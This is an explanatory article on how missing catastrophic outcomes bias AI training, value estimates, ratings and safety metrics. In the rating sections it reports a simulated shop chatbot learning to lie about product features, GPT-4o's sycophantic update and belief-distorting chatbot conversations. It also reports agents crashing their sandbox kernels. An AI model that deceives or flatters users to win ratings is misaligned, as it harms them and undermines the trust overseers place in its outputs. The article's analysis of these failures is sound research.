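# Learning without feedback from catastrophes: what the missing outcomes do to AI training and safety metrics

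## What feedback is missing, and why can it not be collected?

AI systems learn largely from records of past events. A driving system learns from recorded drives, a chatbot from conversations that people have rated, and a walking robot from thousands of attempts to walk. This works well for ordinary mistakes, because the records include them and engineers can train on them, but the worst mistakes are often missing. A crash can destroy the recorder, a user who dies can't rate the conversation, and sensible engineers never let a system try the actions they fear most. The runs that remain in the data therefore mostly ended well. Treating them as typical is survivorship bias, the error of taking the cases that passed a filter to represent all the cases that entered it.

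### Episodes, rewards and telemetry

An episode is one run of a system from start to end, such as a drive, a conversation or an agent's task. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, the system observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and repeats this until the episode ends. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training changes the policy to increase total reward, usually with the help of a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of the total future reward that follows a state or an action. If a delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel and one route succeeds nine times in ten, the robot should learn a value of about 9 for that route. If the failed runs are missing from the log, it will learn a value of 10 instead.

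Chatbots learn from reward labels because nobody can write a formula for a good conversation. A reward label is a score or preference, given by a person or another model, that grades a behaviour. Some labels come from ordinary users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI used to build a reward signal for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The company also tests candidate models with a small group of users before release and compares ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

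Telemetry is the logs, reports and ratings that a company collects while a system is in use. One model's telemetry can shape the next model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes user behaviour as an opaque reward function, because users influence which of a deployed model's outputs enter later training data, and no engineer explicitly specified that influence.

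Safety figures also come from telemetry. Tesla typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, on its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla also receives crash data mostly for crashes that set off such a device. A crash that sets off none of these devices therefore tends to be missing from both the company's data and its published rate.

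### What makes an outcome a catastrophe

For the purposes of learning, a catastrophe is an outcome that nobody can undo and that ends the episode, the record or the ability to correct the system. A chatbot that insults a million people causes harm on a large scale, but this is not a catastrophe in that sense, because the log contains a million examples of the failure and engineers can fix the model that week.

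Even a local catastrophe can cut off feedback. A research robot that walks off a ledge and breaks is a small loss to the world, but it will produce no more data. A person who dies after following a chatbot's advice cannot mark the answer as harmful. At the largest scale, people could lose control of an AI system and be unable to retrain it, even if they understood what went wrong.

Decisions can also become irreversible without a visible accident. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes studying whether automated trading, underwriting and fraud decisions become irreversible in practice before a human has substantively reviewed them. A reviewer who signs off afterwards still produces paperwork, but the feedback comes too late to change the outcome.

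### Wald's aircraft

The usual example of survivorship bias is a story about bombers. In the story, the US military wanted in 1943 to put armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes, mostly on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back.

*The Legend of Abraham Wald*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, reports very little evidence for this scene: two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the wartime Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, and Wald's own technical memoranda. In a postscript, Casselman withdraws some of his indignation because of a later note by Wallis, which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces. Wallis recalled that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits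 on returning planes, and that Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell uniformly over the aircraft. His note supports the story's account of the mistake, but there is no witness account of the dramatic confrontation.

Most of Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980) is about how likely a plane is to survive a given number of hits, not where to put armour. Wald had to estimate this from the surviving planes alone, because no others could be inspected. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which published these memoranda in 1980, notes that analysts had already used his method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

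In his first worked example 400 planes go out and 380 return: 320 without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Among the returning planes, all 60 that took hits survived them, which is true and useless. Wald supposed that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and that every hit left a plane with the same chance $q$ of staying up, whatever hits it had already taken. Now imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane came home. Call the share of planes with $j$ hits in that imaginary mission $b_j$. With real bullets only a fraction $q^j$ of those planes return, so the share that ground crews actually count is $a_j = b_j q^j$. Dividing by $q^j$ recovers the imaginary shares, and since all the shares must add up to one,

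$$\frac{a_1}{q} + \frac{a_2}{q^2} + \dots + \frac{a_n}{q^n} = 1 - a_0 .$$

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.20 and the solution is $q \approx 0.851$, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. About 12 of the 20 missing planes were brought down by their first hit.

Wald's single answer depends heavily on his assumptions. When he let the chance of survival fall with every hit, to somewhere between 80% and 90% of its previous level, he could only calculate a range. For a second set of invented data, the chance of surviving one hit lay between 0.844 and 0.974. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) reads this as an early case of what economists now call partial identification, which means reporting the whole range of answers that the data and the assumptions allow.

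In the fifth memorandum, Wald takes up the question of armour and first shows that damage to returning planes cannot by itself reveal which areas are vulnerable. Suppose a plane has two areas, and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes look the same in both cases, so studying them cannot show which is true. Wald needed to get the distribution of hits from another source, such as the known spread of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets.

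Wald's eighth memorandum uses that outside information in an example about an invented mission. Engines should receive 12.8% of all hits based on their exposed area, but they account for only 11.3% of the hits on returning planes. The estimated chance that a hit is fatal is 0.179 for the engines and 0.114 for the forward fuselage. The parts of the plane other than the engines, forward fuselage and fuel system took 238 of the 399 recorded hits, but the estimated chance there is only 0.038. Wald added that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor", so Casselman goes slightly too far in writing that Wald said nothing about what the military should do. The popular moral is sound, but the engine result is an illustration with made-up numbers. The method also depended on knowing how many planes had set out, because the shares $a_j$ have no denominator without that count.

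### How the feedback goes missing

The simplest failure in AI systems is that the log stops at or before the event. A Tesla can report a crash only if it has a cellular connection and its antenna still works. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry had never reported to the company. Minor crashes go missing as well as severe ones, because the telemetry mostly covers crashes that deploy an airbag, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in NHTSA's 2021 data did. Simulated training has the same problem, because the simulator usually ends an episode at the moment of failure. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) traces a systematic overestimate in one family of learning methods to the loss of what would have happened after that moment.

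Sometimes the machine could have transmitted the data, but the report depended on a person. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to file a claim after a crash. A driver who died cannot file one, though a relative, an insurer or the police may report the crash instead. Road deaths are fairly visible; NHTSA's review of 956 crashes included 29 fatal ones. Fewer people can report on a chatbot conversation in the user's place, because the rating button is on the user's own screen.

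Good safety practice is a third reason feedback goes missing. When a safeguard or a cautious operator steps in, the dangerous action never runs its course. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated robots with a recovery policy that takes over when the learner leaves a designated region. When the researchers replayed the recovery from the logged takeover points of a four-legged robot called Ant, it saved the robot 91.3% of the time under their full method and 70.4% under a variant that lacked one component, based on a single run of each. These figures measure how well the rescue worked, but the log after the takeover does not show what the learner would have done without it.

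Some accidents are missing from the data because they have not happened yet. An accident that occurs in one episode in ten million will probably be absent from the first million. Developers can wait for it, which is slow, or stage it, which may be unacceptable. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives both reasons for the near-total absence of collisions from the standard driving datasets, and adds that the people who record the data usually brake or steer to avoid a collision.

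The last case is a disaster that leaves no one to observe it. Anyone able to check the record will find no such disaster in it, however likely one was.

### Removed outcomes and untried actions

A gap in the data can have two different causes. One is a removed outcome, a catastrophe that happened but is absent from the data, such as an Autopilot crash whose data never reached Tesla's servers. The crash still left a damaged car, and NHTSA could find such crashes because it uses sources beyond the manufacturer's telemetry. Information about a removed outcome therefore exists, but it can be hard to obtain.

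An untried action has an unknown outcome because the data contain no instance of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) deliberately removed every high-risk emergency case from the examples used to train a clinical agent, and the agent never produced the emergency-treatment action. When 30% of the high-risk examples were kept, the agent produced the action in 21% of sampled runs. The agent trained without those cases had an overall value of +0.337 but a value of −0.285 on high-risk cases, so the problem was hard to see in the average score. Further reinforcement learning cannot reward an action that the agent never produces. Even when the agent produced it in 21% of runs, further training could instead strengthen a related habit, such as asking fewer questions.

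Better record-keeping will not help a developer whose system has never faced an emergency, because the developer, unlike the clinical researchers, has no missing cases to put back. To learn what an action would do in an emergency, someone has to try it, simulate it or reason about it from other evidence. The developer's data lack coverage, which is the degree to which data contain the states and actions that a new policy would reach. *Agentic Routing* (2026) proposes training on the logs of earlier AI agents and lists coverage as a requirement for learning from them, along with a record that includes both successes and failures.

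When a recorder breaks or a witness dies, the outcome is removed from the data. When an operator intervenes by braking, whatever the system was about to do goes untried. Rare events are harder to classify. If a dangerous situation has never occurred, every action in it is untried. If it has occurred a hundred times and ended safely by luck each time, the action has been tried, and the only problem is that a hundred trials are too few.

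Whether an outcome is missing also depends on whose data one means. A collision that is absent from one research fleet's logs may have been recorded by another driver's dashcam. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used such footage to train a world model, which generates video of what will happen next on the road. The paper first tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on the view from 100 cars half a second before a real collision. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In one clip, Vista made the van in the car's path vanish. The paper reports 86% for the new model, which had learned from accident videos as well as routine driving.

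Some of that gain may not come from restoring crashes to the training data. The new model's training also put extra weight on the image regions around other road users. Its accident videos came from the same collection as the test clips, so it could have learned to associate that style of footage with crashes. But on uneventful clips from that collection, it generated a false collision only 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the older models, so it was mostly responding to the traffic.

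### Truncation and censoring

Statisticians call data truncated when some cases are missing entirely, and censored when a case is present but its outcome is only partly visible. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) illustrates truncation with a hypothetical study of heart transplants that starts enrolling patients three years after their operations. Everyone who died in those three years is missing. A standard model fitted to the remaining patients substantially overestimates how long some transplants will last, even if the study then follows every enrolled patient perfectly.

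Wald's records of hits were truncated in this way, because hits on lost planes were never recorded. He could use the number of planes sent out to work out how much was missing. A drive is censored when the safety operator takes over, because the log includes the drive up to that point but not how it would have ended under the system's own control. Training runs that hit a time limit are also censored. *Arrive and Survive* counts such a run as survived if no failure has occurred by then, even if the robot was about to topple, and lists this choice among its limitations.

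*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves that discarding censored cases and learning only from the complete ones fails when the system's own action decides what gets censored. In the paper's setting, demand above some threshold is not observed. Suppose a shop sells either 50 or 150 loaves a day with equal probability, so that average demand is 100, and it stocks 100. On the busy days it sells out and never learns how many loaves people wanted. If it drops those days, its recent data show an average demand of 50. If it gives those data equal weight with old, complete records that average 100, its estimate is 75. The shop then stocks 75, sells out on the same days as before, and keeps the same estimate.

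The point at which a safeguard cuts an episode off limits how much of an accident's severity we can observe, just as the stock level limits how much demand we can observe. A learner that skips the interrupted episodes therefore averages over only the mild ones.

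## How do missing catastrophes distort a learned value estimate?

Missing catastrophes usually make a value estimate too high, and a little algebra shows by how much. Suppose an action ends in catastrophe with probability $p$, each catastrophe costs $C$, and the surviving episodes earn $m$ on average. The action's true value is

$$V = (1-p)\,m - p\,C .$$

A learner that sees only the survivors estimates the value as $m$, so its error is

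$$m - V = p\,(m + C) .$$

Here $pC$ is the loss from catastrophes that the learned estimate leaves out, and $pm$ is the reward it wrongly includes for episodes that ended in catastrophe. When the catastrophe is bad enough, nearly all of the error comes from $pC$.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action is always worth 1, while a risky action is worth 2 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and −10,000 in the other. The true value of the risky action is 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −8. If the catastrophic episodes are missing from the data, the remaining episodes average 2, so a learner trained only on those ranks the risky action above the safe one, even though its true value is about nine points lower.

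Collecting more episodes of the same kind can make things worse, because the estimate stays at 2 while the error bars around it shrink. A short but complete record can lead to the same mistake, since 1,000 tries of the risky action have a 37% chance of including no disaster. But more tries make that mistake less likely, and after 10,000 the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

If every action had the same $p$ and $C$, all the estimates would be wrong, but the best action would still have the highest one. When $p$ or $C$ differs between actions, the most dangerous actions have the most inflated estimates, so a learner that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick them.

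An incomplete log can still rank the actions correctly. If nine in ten disasters are missing from a large enough log, the risky action averages 0.999, just below the safe action's 1. If slightly more are missing, the risky action ranks above the safe one.

Like Wald with his count of planes, a developer who knows how many episodes started can estimate $p$ from the number that returned no data. But the surviving data don't contain $C$, so someone has to supply it, perhaps an engineer who sets a penalty or a person who rates the behaviour. The choice matters a lot because, with $p$ at 0.001, the risky action is better if $C$ is less than 998.

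### When a crash looks like a time-out

Most learning systems estimate the value of each state from the reward they just received and the estimated value of the next state, a step called the Bellman update, rather than by averaging whole episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with older planning methods, which start from known probabilities of moving between states. Reinforcement learning has only sampled transitions, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. If the record of a fatal transition is wrong, the learner has no table of probabilities to check it against.

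The update needs a special rule for the last step of an episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives it as

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode truly ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including time-outs} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the number that the learner moves its estimate towards, $r$ is the reward, $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, has a separate signal for each case. "Termination" means there is no more reward to come. "Truncation" means that the clock ran out and the episode could have continued, so the learner adds an estimate of what it would have gone on to earn.

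Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, the discount is 0.999, and each step has a 0.001 chance of a fatal fall. If the log correctly marks falls as endings, the value satisfies $V = 1 + 0.999 \times 0.999 \times V$, which gives about 500. If the log marks them as time-outs, the learner also counts future reward after every fall, so the equation becomes $V = 1 + 0.999\,V$, which gives 1,000. The learner also gets 1,000 if the fatal steps are missing from the log, because every remaining transition leads to another one.

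The correct figure of 500 accounts for the later rewards lost to a fall but includes no penalty for the fall itself. If that penalty is 10,000, the true value is about −4,500, but the learner still computes 1,000.

The error spreads to earlier states because each state's value is calculated from the values of the states after it. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, an overestimate of 1,000 points just before a catastrophe is still 905 points a hundred steps earlier on a path that leads straight there. A state can therefore look attractive because the estimate leaves out a crash many steps later.

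*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes the opposite mistake, treating time-outs as real endings, as common among researchers. If a robot never falls but researchers interrupt it with probability 0.001 at each step, its true value is 1,000, and the mistake cuts the estimate to 500. Marking endings correctly isn't always enough, either. If the learner loses a point at every step, as it might in a task where speed matters, the zero after a fatal ending is the highest value available, so dying early appears better than continuing. The learner then also needs an explicit penalty for dying.

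### Why training on successes favours luck

A complete log can produce the same bias if the training method uses only the good outcomes. In return-conditioned learning, a model learns to predict the next action in past episodes that reached a given score. When a user requests a high score, the model produces the actions that accompanied high scores in those episodes. The best-known example is Decision Transformer.

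Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a small gambling game to show how imitating successful episodes can go wrong. One of the game's three actions always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but has an average reward of −2.5. The training data come from a policy that chose all three actions equally often, and they include every loss. Of the episodes that ended with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds used the sure action and a third were winning gambles. A model that imitates those episodes will gamble a third of the time and earn an average of −0.17, while the sure action would earn 1 every time. More data cannot fix this, because a third of the episodes with a reward of 1 would still be gambles.

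In the example of the safe and risky actions, a return-conditioned model given a target score of 2 will always take the risky action, because no safe episode scored 2.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind reliably hits a target only when

$$P(\text{next state} \mid \text{history}) = P(\text{next state} \mid \text{history, target reached}) .$$

Knowing that an episode reached the target must give you no information about how the environment's random events turned out. A high score usually doesn't meet this condition, because good luck is part of how an episode reaches it.

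The paper also tested both methods on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. Decision Transformer won at most 57% of games, and raising the training data from 5% of the set to all 5 million frames made no difference. The paper's own method, ESPER, won 81%. ESPER groups episodes by what the agent did and labels each one with its group's average score, so a gamble gets the same label whether it won or lost. This works only because the losing episodes are in the data. If they had been missing, the group's average would have been the survivors' average, $m$, and ESPER would have had no data to correct it with.

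### Dropped runs in the training of language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents routinely throw out training episodes, often for good reasons. Gholipour and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey many ways of doing this and warn that selecting finished episodes by reward can bias training, because the remaining episodes no longer represent what the model does.

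One common filter removes technical failures, since punishing a model for a broken server teaches it nothing useful. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a search agent and excludes episodes that failed because of connection time-outs or server errors, along with answers that ran too long or used up the allowed number of turns. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which roughly 16% of a coding agent's early training episodes contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the agent works. After the developers repaired the sandbox and got the rate below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

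Sometimes, though, the agent broke the server. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper about the sandboxes in which DeepSeek trains its agents, describes an agent that ran a text search over the whole machine, opened a special system file and crashed the operating system's kernel. Another agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine, but it ran them in its own container and crashed its own kernel. A filter that discards episodes by error type could drop both as bad luck.

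The effect on training can be large, because many agents learn by comparison within a group. The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever scored above the group's average. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the usual formula for the score of attempt $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s} .$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their own training method, Pu and colleagues leave episodes with infrastructure faults out of the update.

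Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In four attempts it takes a risky shortcut, which succeeds twice and crashes the server twice. In the other four it takes a careful route, which succeeds three times. If the crashes count as failures, the formula gives the shortcut an average score of −0.26 and the careful route +0.26. If the crashes are quarantined, only the shortcut's two successes are counted. Its average score rises to +0.45, the careful route's falls to −0.22, and training pushes the model towards the shortcut.

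Developers can handle bad luck without discarding it. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gave all the attempts in a group the same schedule of simulated tool faults, so that no attempt looked better just because its tools happened to work. Success on the final noisy test averaged 5.1 percentage points higher than with independent schedules. The gain is modest and comes from three training runs per design, and the method missed Sakib's preregistered target for learning speed.

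Episodes that run out of time are a harder case, since some of them would have succeeded. The earlier DeepSWE project reported that excluding them made training more stable. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that when a different coding agent was trained this way, its reward fell steadily until training collapsed. The paper attributes the difference to harder data and to the agent's extensive earlier training on examples.

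Keeping only successful episodes can also remove many lessons that a success rate would not show. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, notes that failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs show how to recover from trouble better than the final successful command does.

Evaluations can have the same gap, and *The Gate, Not the Cache* (2026) shows a good way to test how much it matters. The paper compares methods for speeding up robot-control models by skipping part of their input. Its simulator kept crashing, mostly on the methods that skipped the most, so the researchers recalculated their results with every missing episode counted as a failure of the method that skipped input. All 39 findings that a method had collapsed stayed the same, but 84 findings that a method had done no harm would have flipped. As with Wald's ranges, the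 surviving episodes can't settle whether the methods did harm in those 84 cases.

### What driving models learn from safe drives

Survivorship bias can affect a world model's predictions before anyone computes a value from them. The most direct evidence is in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, where Vista and GEM generated about 10% of imminent crashes and the new model generated 86%.

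The new model was trained on 7,700 short clips of routine driving from the nuScenes dataset, plus 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 uneventful ones from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam videos. The researchers tested it on 100 accident scenes from MM-AU's validation set. They started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before each impact, giving the model one frame and the camera car's upcoming path. The model had to predict what the other road users would do. The researchers then judged whether each generated video contained a collision.

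Vista and GEM did somewhat better when the video started closer to the impact, but their scores were low at all four starting points. In the most common failure, the camera car slowed down or left the path it was supposed to follow, and so avoided the crash. In other videos, the scene froze, or the two vehicles moved at the same speed and the gap between them never closed. These failures account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. Some of them may have little to do with optimism, since a frozen scene could just be a video model breaking down on unfamiliar footage.

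The false-collision rates come from small samples. The new model's 8% rate on uneventful MM-AU clips is 4 clips out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. On 100 ordinary nuScenes clips, none of the three models went above 1%.

Even a 1% false alarm rate could be high on a real road. Suppose that one moment of driving in 10,000 comes just before a crash, and that the new model catches 86% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. Fewer than one in a hundred of its predicted crashes would be real. This is not surprising, because about 40% of its original training clips showed a crash. Accident videos can teach a model what happens when a van pulls out in front of a car, but not how often vans do that, so they leave $p$ unknown.

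The researchers also tested whether better predictions lead to better driving decisions. For each path the car could take, the model generates a video, and a formula scores the video for safety, progress and comfort. The car's planner would choose the path with the highest score. A predicted collision lowers the whole score, so good progress cannot easily make up for it.

The first test used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Choosing paths with Vista's videos gave a benchmark score of 0.637, and choosing with the new model's videos gave 0.783. A perfect chooser would have scored 0.959, so the new model closed a little under half of the gap between Vista and perfect choice. The gain over a typical hour of driving would be smaller, because the choice of path decided the outcome in all of these scenes.

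The other test used a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. A human drove, and the researchers later checked which action each model would have chosen at ten moments in each of six trials. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista was right every time and the new model was right 90% of the time. Once the dummy was entering the van's path, the new model chose to brake every time, and Vista did so 30% of the time. In all three of its mistakes, the new model chose to brake one frame too early.

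We would expect survivorship bias to produce this pattern of good performance when nothing is wrong and poor performance otherwise. But ten moments from the same crossing are not independent tests, so the evidence is closer to six observations than sixty. The van also moved slowly, and neither model ever controlled it. The new model takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video, far too slow for a moving car.

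### Learners that forget their disasters

A learner can also lose catastrophes that it once recorded. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. These networks usually train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. As the learner gets better at avoiding catastrophes, fewer enter the buffer and the old ones drop out. Training continues to change the network, and without catastrophes in the buffer, its value estimates for dangerous actions can rise. A bigger buffer only delays this. Even if the learner keeps all its experience, catastrophes become a tiny share of its training data.

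Lipton and colleagues built a very simple game to show the problem. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but it dies if it walks off the top. The right policy is to climb to a certain height and then step back. A network trained on the game quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it drifted into always moving right and kept dying from time to time. In Cart-Pole, a standard pole-balancing task, failures also settled at a constant rate instead of falling to zero.

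Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It has its own permanent store of dangerous states, which supplies half of every training batch. The learner multiplies the predicted danger by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from its value estimates. On the hill, every learner with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs, whereas replaying the catastrophes more often had not helped. In the video game Seaquest, learners with a fear model scored higher but lost lives about as often as before. The fear model also needs examples of catastrophes to learn from, so it can help retain information about past ones but is no use if none have occurred.

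*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports similar forgetting in the game Pong. The researchers counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen, and they trained a classifier to block every attempt and penalize the agent. The agent mastered the game but still attempted the catastrophe 0.012 times per episode. When the researchers stopped the agent's learning, the rate fell to 0.003.

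Some of those attempts happened because the agent chose actions partly at random, so Saunders and colleagues also tested it always choosing its top-ranked action. It then made 0.079 attempts per episode with learning on and none with learning off. This is good evidence that continued training caused the relapses, though it comes from one game with an artificial catastrophe.

The choice of training prompts could hide a relapse of this kind. Some methods surveyed by Gholipour and colleagues skip prompts that the model already handles well, because those prompts add little to training. If a developer removes such a prompt permanently, nobody will notice if the model later gets worse at it unless someone tests it again.

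### When missing feedback makes estimates too low

Missing feedback can also make a value estimate too pessimistic. A learner that has an early bad experience with an action stops trying it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

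Suppose a new action gives a reward of 3 or −1 with equal probability, so its average value is 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If many learners try the action once, half of them lose 1, give up and keep an estimate of −1. Even if all the others continue and eventually learn the correct value, the average estimate across all the learners is 0, below the true value of 1. This bias arises without anyone deleting data, because half of the learners stopped collecting it after a bad result.

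A learner that overestimates an action's value keeps choosing it and sees outcomes that correct the estimate. An underestimate persists because the learner avoids the action and doesn't see those outcomes. Denrell and March concluded that learners who repeat what has worked for them become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, including ones that are better on average.

A cat that survives a burn from a hot stove underestimates the value of sitting on stoves because it remembers the burn. If hot stoves were fatal, the surviving cats would all have sat on cold ones, and their records would make stoves look perfectly safe. Whether missing feedback makes an estimate too low or too high therefore depends on whether the bad outcome stays in the record.

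The same agent can make both errors. A coding agent might avoid a useful command because it happened to fail on the first few tries, and overrate a dangerous one because its crashes were quarantined from the training data. Pessimism, which lowers estimates where data are thin, would help with the dangerous command only if the agent also had little data on it. It could also make the agent even less willing to retry the useful command.

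## Do human ratings and reward labels fill the gap?

Human ratings fill part of the gap, because a person can reject a dangerous answer before anyone gets hurt. But people usually rate a chatbot's answer before its consequences occur, and those who suffer the worst consequences may never rate it.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with pairs of answers. A chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, $r$. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the usual formula for fitting it. The formula assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

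$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} .$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible under this formula. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more common. A penalty limits how much the chatbot's behaviour changes.

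Comparisons of this kind contain little information about how bad an outcome is. If 99 raters in 100 reject an answer, the fitted gap is about 4.6, whether they reject it because it is rude or because it could kill someone. The harm from a catastrophe, $C$, was already missing from the surviving episodes, and these ratings do not supply it. Raters could reveal more about $C$ by choosing between a certain small harm and a small chance of a large one, but ordinary chatbot comparisons don't include such choices.

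### Ratings come before the consequences

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy will usually rate the answer before the television arrives, and a paid rater never buys it. The rating is therefore partly a forecast, and a chatbot can raise it by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop, where the chatbot had information on the features of three products. A larger language model played a customer who had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. The larger model also compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. The customer's true payoff was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with a higher payoff for a lower price.

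In one version, the customer compared the conversations without learning whether the purchase was suitable. Training on these comparisons taught the chatbot to say that products had features they lacked. Average satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average payoff fell to −0.71, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement.

Real conversations show a milder form of the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a theory that neighbours were spying on them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

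The ratings seemed to depend on whether users had noticed the harm. Users who had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it had written, often said in the same conversation that they regretted it, and they rated these conversations well below average. When users had adopted false beliefs, their ratings were still above average. This comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

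Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct for this. They took 360 prompts designed to invite such problems, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and picked the best with the reward model. The reward model was less biased than the raw ratings, but choosing from more answers did not much change the share of harmful ones.

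### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty, and the company decided to release the update based on the positive user results.

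OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One was the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis, and neither statement includes an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

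OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday after monitoring usage and user feedback, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It could do this because the flattery was common and easy to see, and because it still had the old model. The update was not a catastrophe. If it had caused a rare harm that took months to develop, a weekend of monitoring would probably have missed it. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let expert concerns block a launch even when user ratings look good.

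### Harmed users may not rate at all

Asking for ratings later would help only if the people who were harmed still answered. Data from online shopping suggests many would not. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) examined more than 44 million eBay transactions from October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them but opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, even though a dispute takes much more effort. So at least six in ten disputed purchases received no negative feedback.

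Some of those buyers may have kept quiet because eBay feedback is not anonymous and sellers sometimes retaliated. Chatbot users have no reason to fear retaliation. But unhappy buyers also left eBay. In an experiment, Nosko and Tadelis changed eBay's search results to favour better sellers for a random group of buyers, and those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again.

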